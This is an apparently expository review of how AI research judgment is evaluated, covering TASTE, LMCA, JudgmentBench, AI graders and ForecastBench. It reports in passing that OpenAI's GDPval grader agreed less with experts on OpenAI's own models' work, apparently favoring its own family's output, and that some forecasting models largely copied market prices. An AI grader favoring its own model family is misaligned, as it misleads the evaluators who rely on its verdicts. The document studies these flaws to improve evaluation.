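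Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical output from a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time researcher). For each question, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers worked on each question. Each researcher first had 90 minutes alone for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, then an hour to discuss the same five with a partner before revising their scores.

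The team then checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two people who had not been part of that discussion. This is how often they agreed, in percent, when choosing between proposals written for the same question:

| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56 | 46 |
| Medium | 49 | 42 |
| Strong | 59 | 68 |
| All | 53 | 49 |

Baig and colleagues present a rise in agreement from 53 to 68 percent as a main result, but it combines the effect of discussion with that of keeping only strongly confident judgments. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which went from 53 to 49 percent across all judgments. It does seem to have helped among the strongly confident. Averaging two partners' scores from before the discussion gave 57 percent, no better than the 59 percent for individuals, so the partners apparently learned something by talking. But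 the 68 percent figure rests on 58 comparisons, which makes it uncertain by about 12 points either way. It is also the highest of six combinations of confidence and stage, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to be partly luck.

For the benchmark, the team kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. Few pairs passed this filter because 72 percent of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so the team also compared proposals written for different questions. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

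The estimate depends on how the pairs are scored and which ones are included. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took one person's score for the first proposal and another's for the second. This adds noise, because one person may give a 3 where another would give a 4. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent, which would put the ceiling at about 91 percent under the simple formula. But when they removed every pair containing one of the four most common proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 fell to 70 percent.

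Fable 5's lead over the other 18 models was slight, with Kimi K3 at 59 percent and Grok 4.5 at 58. The ranking means little given the margin of error, and even Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance. With a correction for label errors, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 percent. When Fable 5 could see the questions behind the proposals, it was right on 69 percent of pairs from different questions but only 31 percent of the 18 pairs from the same question.

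In the main prompt, the team asked each model to predict what a particular researcher had preferred. When the team asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 percent, Grok 4.5's fell from 58 to 50, and Fable 5's stayed at 60. Some models did better when given examples of the researchers' earlier ratings, but often by using shortcuts that predicted a person's scores without judging the research. For example, one model reasoned that one researcher usually gave a 3 and marked down proposals that relied on synthetic data.

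The comparison also favors the humans, because the labels come from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models had no such discussion. TASTE is evidence that current models trail researchers under those conditions, but it does not establish that a model would do worse than one researcher who had six minutes to read each proposal alone.

### LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

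A verdict on a research plan combines many judgments. Experts may agree more when they judge only a single argument, which is the idea behind LMCA. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Philosophers have not settled whether the theory is true, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of good is nearly irrelevant to someone who has defended it only for finite cases.

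Each item in LMCA pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it. Raters score the critique from 0 to 1 on how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how correct and clear it is. They also record whether the critique sticks to one issue and how much of it is irrelevant, then give an overall rating.

One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts rated a different critique between 0.95 and 1. It points out that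 the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, since calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral ones.

To test their own reliability, four to six people rated the same critiques from a set of 52, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. On a combined measure of error that runs from 0 to 1, the raters' initial scores were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the group's final average, and their scores after discussion were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, then the best model, was 0.17 away, partly because the final average included each rater's scores but not GPT-5's. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, reduced her distance from 0.12 to 0.08 before any discussion, mostly by rechecking her ratings, so much of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from careless reading.

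Since then the dataset has grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, which republishes the results, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The project estimates the ceiling for this score at about 85. If the experts' errors are random, the ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the labels' reliability, so a ceiling of 0.85 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.72.

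LMCA makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other two tests count for 20 percent each: ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent with one another, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A perfect model should score about 100 on those two and 85 on LMCA, so the ceiling for the index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100). *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest score on August 10, 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. Fable 5 already answers 98 percent of the decision theory questions correctly.

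Opus 5 therefore leads one test of judgment and scores near chance on another. This may be partly because LMCA has a wider range of quality. It includes many plainly bad critiques, and a model can get a decent correlation by separating those from the good ones. TASTE's proposals had all passed several rounds of selection, and even the pairs with a clear label compare two polished plans by the same model. The tests also require different skills. A judge can often find the flaw in a philosophical argument by reading it, but the flaw in a research plan may depend on how an experiment would turn out.

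Style could also inflate LMCA scores. AI-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and long ones by the project's members are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognizing who wrote each critique. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post from the project, offers some evidence on this. Before training, a small open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave 29 percent of the worst AI-written critiques a score of 0.9 or more. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave none of them such a score and closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8. The gains remained when the team reworded the critiques, so the model had not merely memorized their phrasing. It may still have learned cues that survive rewording, such as how specific a critique is.

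### Objections to using agreement as the key

TASTE's filters probably remove the hardest cases, because they leave out pairs that a researcher found close. Those are the cases where a research manager needs the most help. Baig and colleagues reply that human judgment has to serve as the truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, and that the truth is unclear when humans disagree. This is a good defense of the labels, but even a future score of 77 percent would not show how well a model judges close calls. Today's low scores are still informative, because a model that fails on clear cases is unlikely to do well on close ones. LMCA's makers deliberately added critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed. This keeps the test hard for models, but people may find those critiques easy to judge.

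Another worry is that a few people with similar views supplied most of the labels. In TASTE, one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and a second supplied 27. All ten researchers came through two organizations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research center. The proposals lean the same way, because the AI agent that chose the final three for each question favored those resembling MATS's human-written proposals. Baig and colleagues accept that their researchers may not be representative and note that a wider spread of researchers checked the labels, but these came from the same ten people. A better check would be to recruit academics skeptical of this research agenda and see how far agreement falls.

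LMCA depends even more on one person, since Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of its 1,461 critiques. But Cooper and colleagues report that raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was right still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Differences over what a text meant caused more trouble than differences of philosophical opinion. They concede that other raters might have produced different results.

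A model with better judgment than its raters would also lose points whenever it was right and they were wrong. Such losses cannot explain the low scores on TASTE unless the labels are much worse than the agreement figures suggest, because a perfect judge should score 77 percent or more. They become a serious problem near the ceiling. A model that scored 85 on LMCA might be as good as the experts, might be better than they are, or might have learned to copy their habits.

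LMCA includes a partial remedy. Cooper reviewed her largest disagreements with the strongest AI judges and could add revised ratings, with the originals kept on record. A real flaw identified by a model can therefore change the label, provided the expert recognizes it on review. Baig and colleagues defend agreement as a goal in itself because a model that predicts experts' judgments well could stand in for their feedback and speed up safety research. That is a reasonable goal for a model meant to replace a reviewer, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model's research judgment has surpassed that of the people overseeing it, because agreement with them cannot show by how much. Measuring that requires doing the research to see which plans work. Si, Yang and Hashimoto did this by having researchers carry out ideas that others had already rated.

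## Scoring with rubrics and with AI graders

Carrying out research plans takes months, and a blind panel like GDPval's can cost around $170,000 for each model. Panels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), an expert-graded test of executive decisions, notes that a new batch of experts would produce different numbers, and that the original experts may be gone when the next models arrive. Evaluators therefore look for cheaper methods they can reuse on every new model. One is a rubric, a written list of criteria with points. Another is an AI grader, a language model that scores or compares work in place of an expert. Many evaluations combine the two.

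### Splitting one judgment into many

Suppose a city expects its reservoir to fall 10 percent short of demand next summer, and a model writes a memo advising the council what to do. Two experts who each gave the memo a mark out of ten might easily differ by three points. A rubric asks them smaller questions:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the size of the shortfall and cites a source | 2 |
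| Compares at least three options | 2 |
| Estimates the cost and water yield of each option | 2 |
| Says who would pay | 1 |
| Recommends one option and gives reasons | 2 |
| Explains the main risk of that option | 1 |
| Cites a law or figure that does not exist | −3 |

Experts who disagree about the memo's overall quality will probably agree on whether it compares three options, and someone who knows little about water policy could check most of the rubric's items. The rubric also shows where a memo lost points, so the council's staff could see what to fix.

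Suppose the memo recommends a desalination plant. It cites the city's own forecast, compares the plant with a pipeline and with repairing leaks, and estimates the cost and yield of all three. It says water customers would pay, gives its reasons, and warns that construction could run over budget. The memo scores 10 out of 10, but the plant would take six years to build and the city will run short of water next summer.

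The rubric's author can add a line requiring the measure to take effect in time. The next memo might then recommend a ban on watering lawns in a city that banned it last year. Each new line covers a failure somebody has already thought of, but a good adviser also notices failures that nobody listed. Adding up the points makes this worse, because a flaw that ruins the advice may lose no more points than a missing detail. An evaluator can give an automatic zero for failing certain criteria, but still has to know in advance which ones matter that much.

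### JudgmentBench: two methods on the same legal work

It is hard to test whether experts judge better with a rubric or by simple preference, because neither method can serve as the standard for the other. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this by producing work whose intended quality they knew. They took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to the legal AI company Harvey, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor. Claude Opus 4.6 then did each task at three levels, with instructions calling for excellent, good or intermediate analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. The team deliberately kept the differences subtle, and GPT-5.4 picked the excellent version over the good one only 69% of the time.

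Fifty-one practicing lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the results. A lawyer scored the three versions on one task with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task, then compared the three versions on the next task in pairs. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

In direct comparisons, they preferred the version meant to be better 67 percent of the time. Their rubric scores were higher for that version 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The difference grew when Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on each task to rank the three levels. They compared each ranking with the intended order using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the orders match, 0.5 if two neighboring levels are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Over the 30 tasks, the correlation averaged 0.91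 for preferences and 0.15 for rubrics.

Pooling helped preferences so much because about 17 lawyers voted on each pair of levels in each task. The majority of 17 independent votes is right about 93 percent of the time if each vote is right 67 percent of the time, but only about 64 percent of the time if each is right 54 percent of the time. Preferences were also quicker, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each, compared with 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

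In about three-quarters of cases, two versions of different quality earned the same points on a given rubric criterion. For example, an excellent brief and a mediocre one can both earn the points for mentioning the filing deadline.

The advantage of preferences is probably smaller than these correlations suggest, because the better versions were usually longer. In 300 further comparisons, Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse version so that it became the longer one. They estimate that about 66 percent of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share from the overall result would leave the lawyers with a success rate of about 56 percent, close to the rubrics' 54. Some of the extra length was presumably substance, since covering more edge cases takes more words. The rubrics may also have measured something else, since they listed what an answer to a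 particular task should contain, while the instructions to Claude varied general qualities such as nuance. Rubrics written to assess those qualities might have done better.

Preferences still seem better than rubrics for ranking legal work when expert time is limited, though their advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers. But an evaluator who needs to know what went wrong with a piece of work will want a rubric.

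### Building and checking an AI grader

The simplest AI grader is a language model given a prompt that contains the task, the rubric, a description of each possible score and the work itself. The model returns a score. For a pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two pieces of work and the model picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on AI graders, notes that single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift if the evaluator changes the grader, but that pairwise comparison is harder to scale because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so that twenty models make 190 pairs.

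Before relying on an AI grader, the evaluator has experts mark a sample of the same kind of work and measures how closely the grader's scores match theirs. For *PLawBench* (2026), another test of legal work, three legal experts graded each response to at least a tenth of the questions in every area of law. *PLawBench* used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview as its grader because that model's scores correlated better with the experts' scores than GPT-5.1's or Qwen3-Max's did. Choosing the best of several candidates slightly overstates the winner's accuracy, so a careful evaluator would measure it again on fresh work.

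More elaborate graders are not necessarily better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five designs on work that people had already scored: school essays, biology answers, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. The plain design put the whole rubric into one prompt. The other four had an AI rewrite the rubric, asked about each item separately, split the rubric into weighted subcriteria, or searched automatically for better wording. For the models tested, the single prompt was the most accurate overall. Splitting the rubric into subcriteria, which divided the judgment more finely than the experts had, consistently did worse.

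Dev and colleagues also report that the average error of single-prompt graders was lower than that of baseline graders by 9 to 25 percent of the scoring scale. But the baselines were weaker models with the same kind of prompt, so this improvement came largely from better models. In several cases the graders matched or beat people without expertise at less than a thousandth of the cost, but each comparison included only three such people. The graders were models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and current models might make better use of the elaborate designs.

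OpenAI built GDPval's AI grader on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the grader agreed with experts 66 percent of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and mistakes are independent, those rates mean an expert is right about 82 percent of the time and the grader about 74 percent. The grader could not score 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that required internet access or programming languages other than Python.

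The grader also agreed with experts less often on files from OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to evidence that models favor their own output. This is a serious fault in a grader that OpenAI might use to compare its models with a rival's, and it isn't visible in the average agreement of 66 percent. Evaluators should therefore measure agreement separately for each model they test.

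Yang and colleagues also tested eight AI graders in JudgmentBench. All eight recovered the intended quality more often by comparing versions than by scoring them with rubrics. GPT-5.4 gave better work more points for meeting the criteria, but it also deducted more for faults, which cancelled the gain. Its rubric rankings improved substantially when the team ignored the deductions.

### Known biases and measured remedies

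Besides favoring their own family of models, AI graders often favor whichever answer comes first or second. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini strongly prefers the second position. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, which can leave many pairs undecided. Another is to estimate the size of the bias and subtract it. In one experiment from the same paper, a Llama model was limited to 120 queries to find the best items in a list. It found 50 percent of them without any correction for bias and 61 percent with one. Choosing the most informative comparisons raised the figure to 82 percent with the correction, but only to 51 percent without it.

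Graders also tend to prefer long answers and answers with lists, whatever their quality, according to earlier findings reviewed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Yang and colleagues tested lawyers by lengthening the worse answer and counting how many verdicts changed, and the same test would work on AI graders.

Confident wording may have a similar effect. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles from a national assessment of British research. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to articles whose abstracts contained phrases claiming novelty. In 30 of 34 subject areas, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. The phrases themselves may have raised the scores, since these articles tended to rank higher by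 ChatGPT's scores than by the average scores human assessors gave their departments. However, articles that claim to be novel may also really be more novel.

A grader can also apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that this happens much less when the grader first writes out its criteria for the question and then uses them for every pair. Such a rubric makes the grading more consistent even if its criteria are imperfect.

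### Judging whether an idea is new

These remedies deal with biases that evaluators know about. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, found that graders can also change their verdicts for reasons that are hard to anticipate. The study tested how six Anthropic and OpenAI models judge the novelty of research ideas, which developers of AI research systems often have AI graders assess.

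The ideas came from submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The novel group consisted of accepted papers in the top tenth of their area whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. The less novel group met the opposite conditions. In a second test, the team compared the novel papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt, without access to the literature. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs without knowing where either idea came from. The professor chose the human idea every time, including in the 25 pairs that the strongest grader had got wrong.

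Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one feature of the grader at a time. In one prompt, they told it that conference reviewers had found only one of two ideas novel and asked which one. In another, they left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. On pairs with an AI-written idea, the second prompt lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8 percent of pairs. They counted a tie as a wrong answer, so part of the drop may reflect indecision. On pairs of human ideas, the same change lowered accuracy by only about 7 points for GPT-5.4 and about 21 for Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who had tested both models only on human ideas would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier grader, but it was the less steady of the two on pairs with an AI-written idea.

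More elaborate grading helped little. Reducing the models' reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. Supplying five related abstracts raised some graders' accuracy by up to 16 points but misled others. One grader correctly called an idea novel for the way it combined two concepts, but after seeing a separate paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. Two specialized novelty checkers scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest ordinary prompt, which cost as little as 1/32 as much.

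The study's labels are debatable, especially the assumption that every AI-written idea was less novel than its human counterpart. But even if the labels are wrong, a grader that gives opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong at least once. This instability also affects comparisons between AI systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues had graders compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. A developer could therefore report a large gain in novelty, or none, depending on the prompt's wording.

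Other studies find that AI graders overrate AI-written ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI graders rated AI-written research questions as highly novel and favored them even more in direct comparisons, while human experts disagreed. SnyderBench's panel included AI graders, so such a bias would have helped the models, which makes their poor results on research questions more convincing.

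Training an AI grader on human ratings seems to work better than changing its prompt. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-written ideas derived from their own papers. AI graders, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. Having the graders look up literature or play the part of a scientist helped slightly. A small open model trained on the ratings beat the leading models by up to 27 percent and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the scientists favored ideas that resembled their own, and a grader trained on their ratings may learn the same preference.

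### AI-written reviews of research papers

AI graders have also judged criticism of research. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), a Harvard working paper from October, uses drafts from a university service that pays outside experts to comment on unpublished papers. The experts had written 134 reviews of 124 papers. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 percent rated their review as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers twice, once under the experts' guidelines and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

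GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews without knowing which was which. It considered only topics it had marked as relevant after reading the paper without the reviews, so reviews of a paper without figures would not be compared on their discussion of figures. According to King and Worthington, the AI review ranked higher in 87 to 100 percent of pairs, both overall and on each topic. Former editors of major journals also compared a sample of the reviews blind and preferred the AI's in a large majority of cases, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

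Since GPT-5.5 and Claude come from different companies, a preference for its own model family cannot explain GPT-5.5's verdicts. A general preference for AI prose could, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. They report that the AI reviews won on every measure they constructed. Another concern is that the two models learned from much of the same text and may miss the same flaws in a paper. If a human expert raised a problem that neither model could recognize, GPT-5.5 might give the expert little credit for it. GPT-5.5's preference is good evidence that the AI reviews were better in ways that current models can recognize.

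The editors' preference makes it unlikely that the result is merely a quirk of AI graders. Editors have read many reviews and know what authors find useful. But they judged only a sample, and no editor is an expert on every subject. When a paper is unfamiliar, an editor can more easily tell whether a criticism is clear and specific than whether it is correct. King and Worthington checked the reviews against the manuscripts, which is a better test of accuracy. They found that the AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, and no invented sources.

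The study did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. A direct test would randomly assign each author one kind of review and compare the revised papers. The study also did not cover the choice of what to publish, since the service told its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suited a particular journal. Turner (2026) argues in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that this choice still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. Finding faults in a paper is a different skill from picking the better of two plans, and most models on TASTE did little better than chance at the latter.

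### How many expert labels an AI grader can save

A small number of expert labels can correct for an AI grader's bias. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and the grader passes 80 percent of them. Experts grade 200 of the same answers and pass 84 percent, while the grader passed 79 percent of those 200. The grader seems to be five points too harsh, so the corrected score is 85 percent. The evaluator does not need to know whether length, style or something else caused the bias.

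Dorner and colleagues proved that when an AI grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method can use it to reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, compared with averaging the experts' marks alone.

AI verdicts are cheap, so an evaluator can collect enough to know the grader's average almost exactly. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, which depends on the 200 expert labels. If the grader matches the experts on almost every answer, the differences between them are nearly all zero, and 200 labels are enough to estimate the correction precisely. If they often disagree, the correction is uncertain and the AI verdicts add little.

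How much they add depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's marks and the experts' marks on the same answers. With the best possible method, n expert labels are worth at most

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader. If ρ² is 0.9, each expert label can do the work of ten, and if ρ² is 0.5, it can do the work of two.

Finally, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the grader is no more accurate than the model. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader makes ten mistakes. At its most useful, the grader fails all ten wrong answers and also ten right ones. Only half of its 20 fails are then real errors, ρ² is 0.44, and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. A useless grader that passed every answer would also make ten mistakes. A more accurate grader has the same problem if the model improves too, because it still makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

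In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the best possible saving was less than half, and often much less, except when leading models graded a far weaker one.

Leaving the bias uncorrected can be worse, since it may reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator uses GPT-4's answers as the key to a set of yes-or-no questions and tests several models that are right wherever GPT-4 is right. The better models also answer correctly where GPT-4 is wrong, but each of those answers counts as an error, so the best model gets the lowest score. Even with a grader that agrees with experts 85 percent of the time, an evaluator can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

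AI grading can make even fewer expert labels necessary when checking an answer is easier than producing it. With a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the model, each expert label could be as informative as up to four labels without the grader. A good rubric might achieve this by turning a difficult judgment into easy checks, provided the checks cover what the experts care about. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected AI grading has its greatest advantage over human grading when the model's true score is near 50 percent. For such a model, a grader that is right 90 percent of the time could make each expert label as informative as about 2.8 labels, compared with at most 1.8 for a model that scores 90 percent.

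The grader therefore helps least in evaluating the strongest models. GPT-5.5 beat or tied professionals in about 85 percent of GDPval comparisons. If OpenAI's grader agreed with experts on 66 percent of all these comparisons, then out of every 100 files it would, at best, reject the 15 losing ones along with 34 that won or tied. Each expert label would then be worth only about 1.2 labels without the grader, so a panel that would cost $170,000 without the grader would still cost about $140,000 with it.

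## Forecasting questions as a test of judgment

Grading by expert panels, rubrics or AI models relies on opinions about a piece of work, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happens. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a bill will pass by June. Nobody knows the outcome when the model replies, so it cannot be in the model's training data. By June the outcome is known, and every forecaster is scored against it, so a grader's taste in prose does not affect the score.

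Philip Tetlock found that the political experts he studied did little better than random guessing. In later forecasting tournaments, he found that some people were accurate year after year. These superforecasters are now the usual human standard for AI systems.

### The Brier score

A forecaster who says 70 percent is neither right nor wrong when the event fails to happen, so evaluators need a way to score probabilities. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, use the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is

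(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Evaluators average this over many questions, and a lower average is better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f. The expected score is

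p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster has no control over the last term, p(1 − p). The term before it is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so an honest forecast has the lowest expected score. For example, someone who believes there is a 70 percent chance of water rationing next summer expects a score of 0.21 by answering 70 percent, 0.30 by answering 100 percent, and 0.25 by answering 50 percent.

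Simpler rules can reward exaggeration. If evaluators scored forecasts by the absolute difference between f and o, the same forecaster would expect a score of 0.42 for an honest answer and a better score, 0.30, for claiming certainty. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, show that the expected difference changes linearly with f, so the best answer is 0 or 100 percent unless the forecaster thinks the odds are even.

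Because of the term p(1 − p), a Brier score also means little on its own. The term is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event that is 99 percent certain, so a forecaster with a score of 0.05 may be highly skilled or may have answered easy questions.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test for which it releases 500 questions every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). Half are dataset questions, which software writes from templates using public records such as share prices, economic statistics and Wikipedia tables. One from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites where people bet on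 events or post probabilities. One asked whether US health authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before 2026.

The software assembles each question set ten days before forecasts are due and records the current market price, which serves as the crowd's probability. Entrants on the main leaderboard see this price and can use search tools, train their models further or combine several models. According to Karger and colleagues, AI developers receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time to answer them by hand. Dataset questions require several forecasts of the same quantity, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

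ForecastBench updates its scores nightly as outcomes become known. A new system joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, because Bastani and colleagues found that a system's score takes about that long to become reliable. Until a market question resolves, ForecastBench scores forecasts against the market's latest price, a proxy that usually becomes more accurate as the resolution date approaches.

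Forecasters who enter in different months answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts each score for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market probability of an event is 80 percent, a forecaster gives it 70 percent, and it does not happen. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.49 and the market's is 0.64, so the adjusted score is −0.15. The forecast was poor, but the negative adjusted score means it was better than the market's.

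Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model separates the forecaster's effect on each score from the question's. A question that nearly everyone does badly on counts as hard. Forecasters can be compared only if the questions they answered overlap, directly or through other forecasters. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, but both shared questions with other AI models, so their scores can be compared through those models, as two chess players who never met can be compared through a common opponent.

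The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who took part for nine days in July 2024. Each first answered 20 questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them. Their median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for a sample of the general public and 0.122 for the best model on the same questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

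### Parity in July 2026

By October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected parity for November 2026. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues moved the estimate to May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came out in July 2026, near the early end of that range. The top system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model review their reasoning and give a final probability. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters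 on dataset questions in May.

For overall accuracy, the institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally good, and got a p-value of 0.41. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the same direction, about 41 percent of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests did not detect a difference between these systems and the superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. The institute wrote that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

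### The age of the human sample

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The systems improve every few months, while the human forecasts remain fixed and cover questions that today's systems never saw. The institute had acknowledged that the statistical method for comparing the two becomes less reliable over time.

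Good Judgment added that superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, while those in the sample worked "largely alone". That description understates the group stage in the second half of the nine days. But the forecasters did not have weeks to update their forecasts, and they made them before today's AI tools were available.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. A new round would have people and current systems answer the same questions. Good Judgment would still object unless superforecasters could also update their forecasts and some questions came from real decision-makers.

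### Copying the market

The second dispute is about whether models copy market prices. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Because prediction markets are accurate, a model can score well by copying them without using any judgment. Good Judgment complained that nobody had examined whether the top systems in July were doing something similar.

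The superforecasters could also see the market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, quotes one who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." It is therefore fair to ask how much information both people and machines added beyond the market price.

Dominus examined 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 did reliably worse than the market, and none did reliably better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. Two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, would have passed if tested alone. They beat the market by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points, respectively. Chance alone should produce about two such results among the entries that were not clearly worse than the market, but other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

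The test was harsher than it may appear, because it compared forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, while the prompt gave a price from ten days earlier. Copying the older price would have scored about 0.008 worse than using the newer one. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they saw and still scored worse than the newer price, which reflected ten more days of news. But when Dominus calculated the score for copying the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard were at or below it.

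ForecastBench also runs its own models, which have no search tools, with and without the market price. It scores them on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. On market questions, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With the price they scored 68.1, but copying it exactly would have scored 70.9, so their changes to it made the forecasts worse on average. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, seem to have improved on the price.

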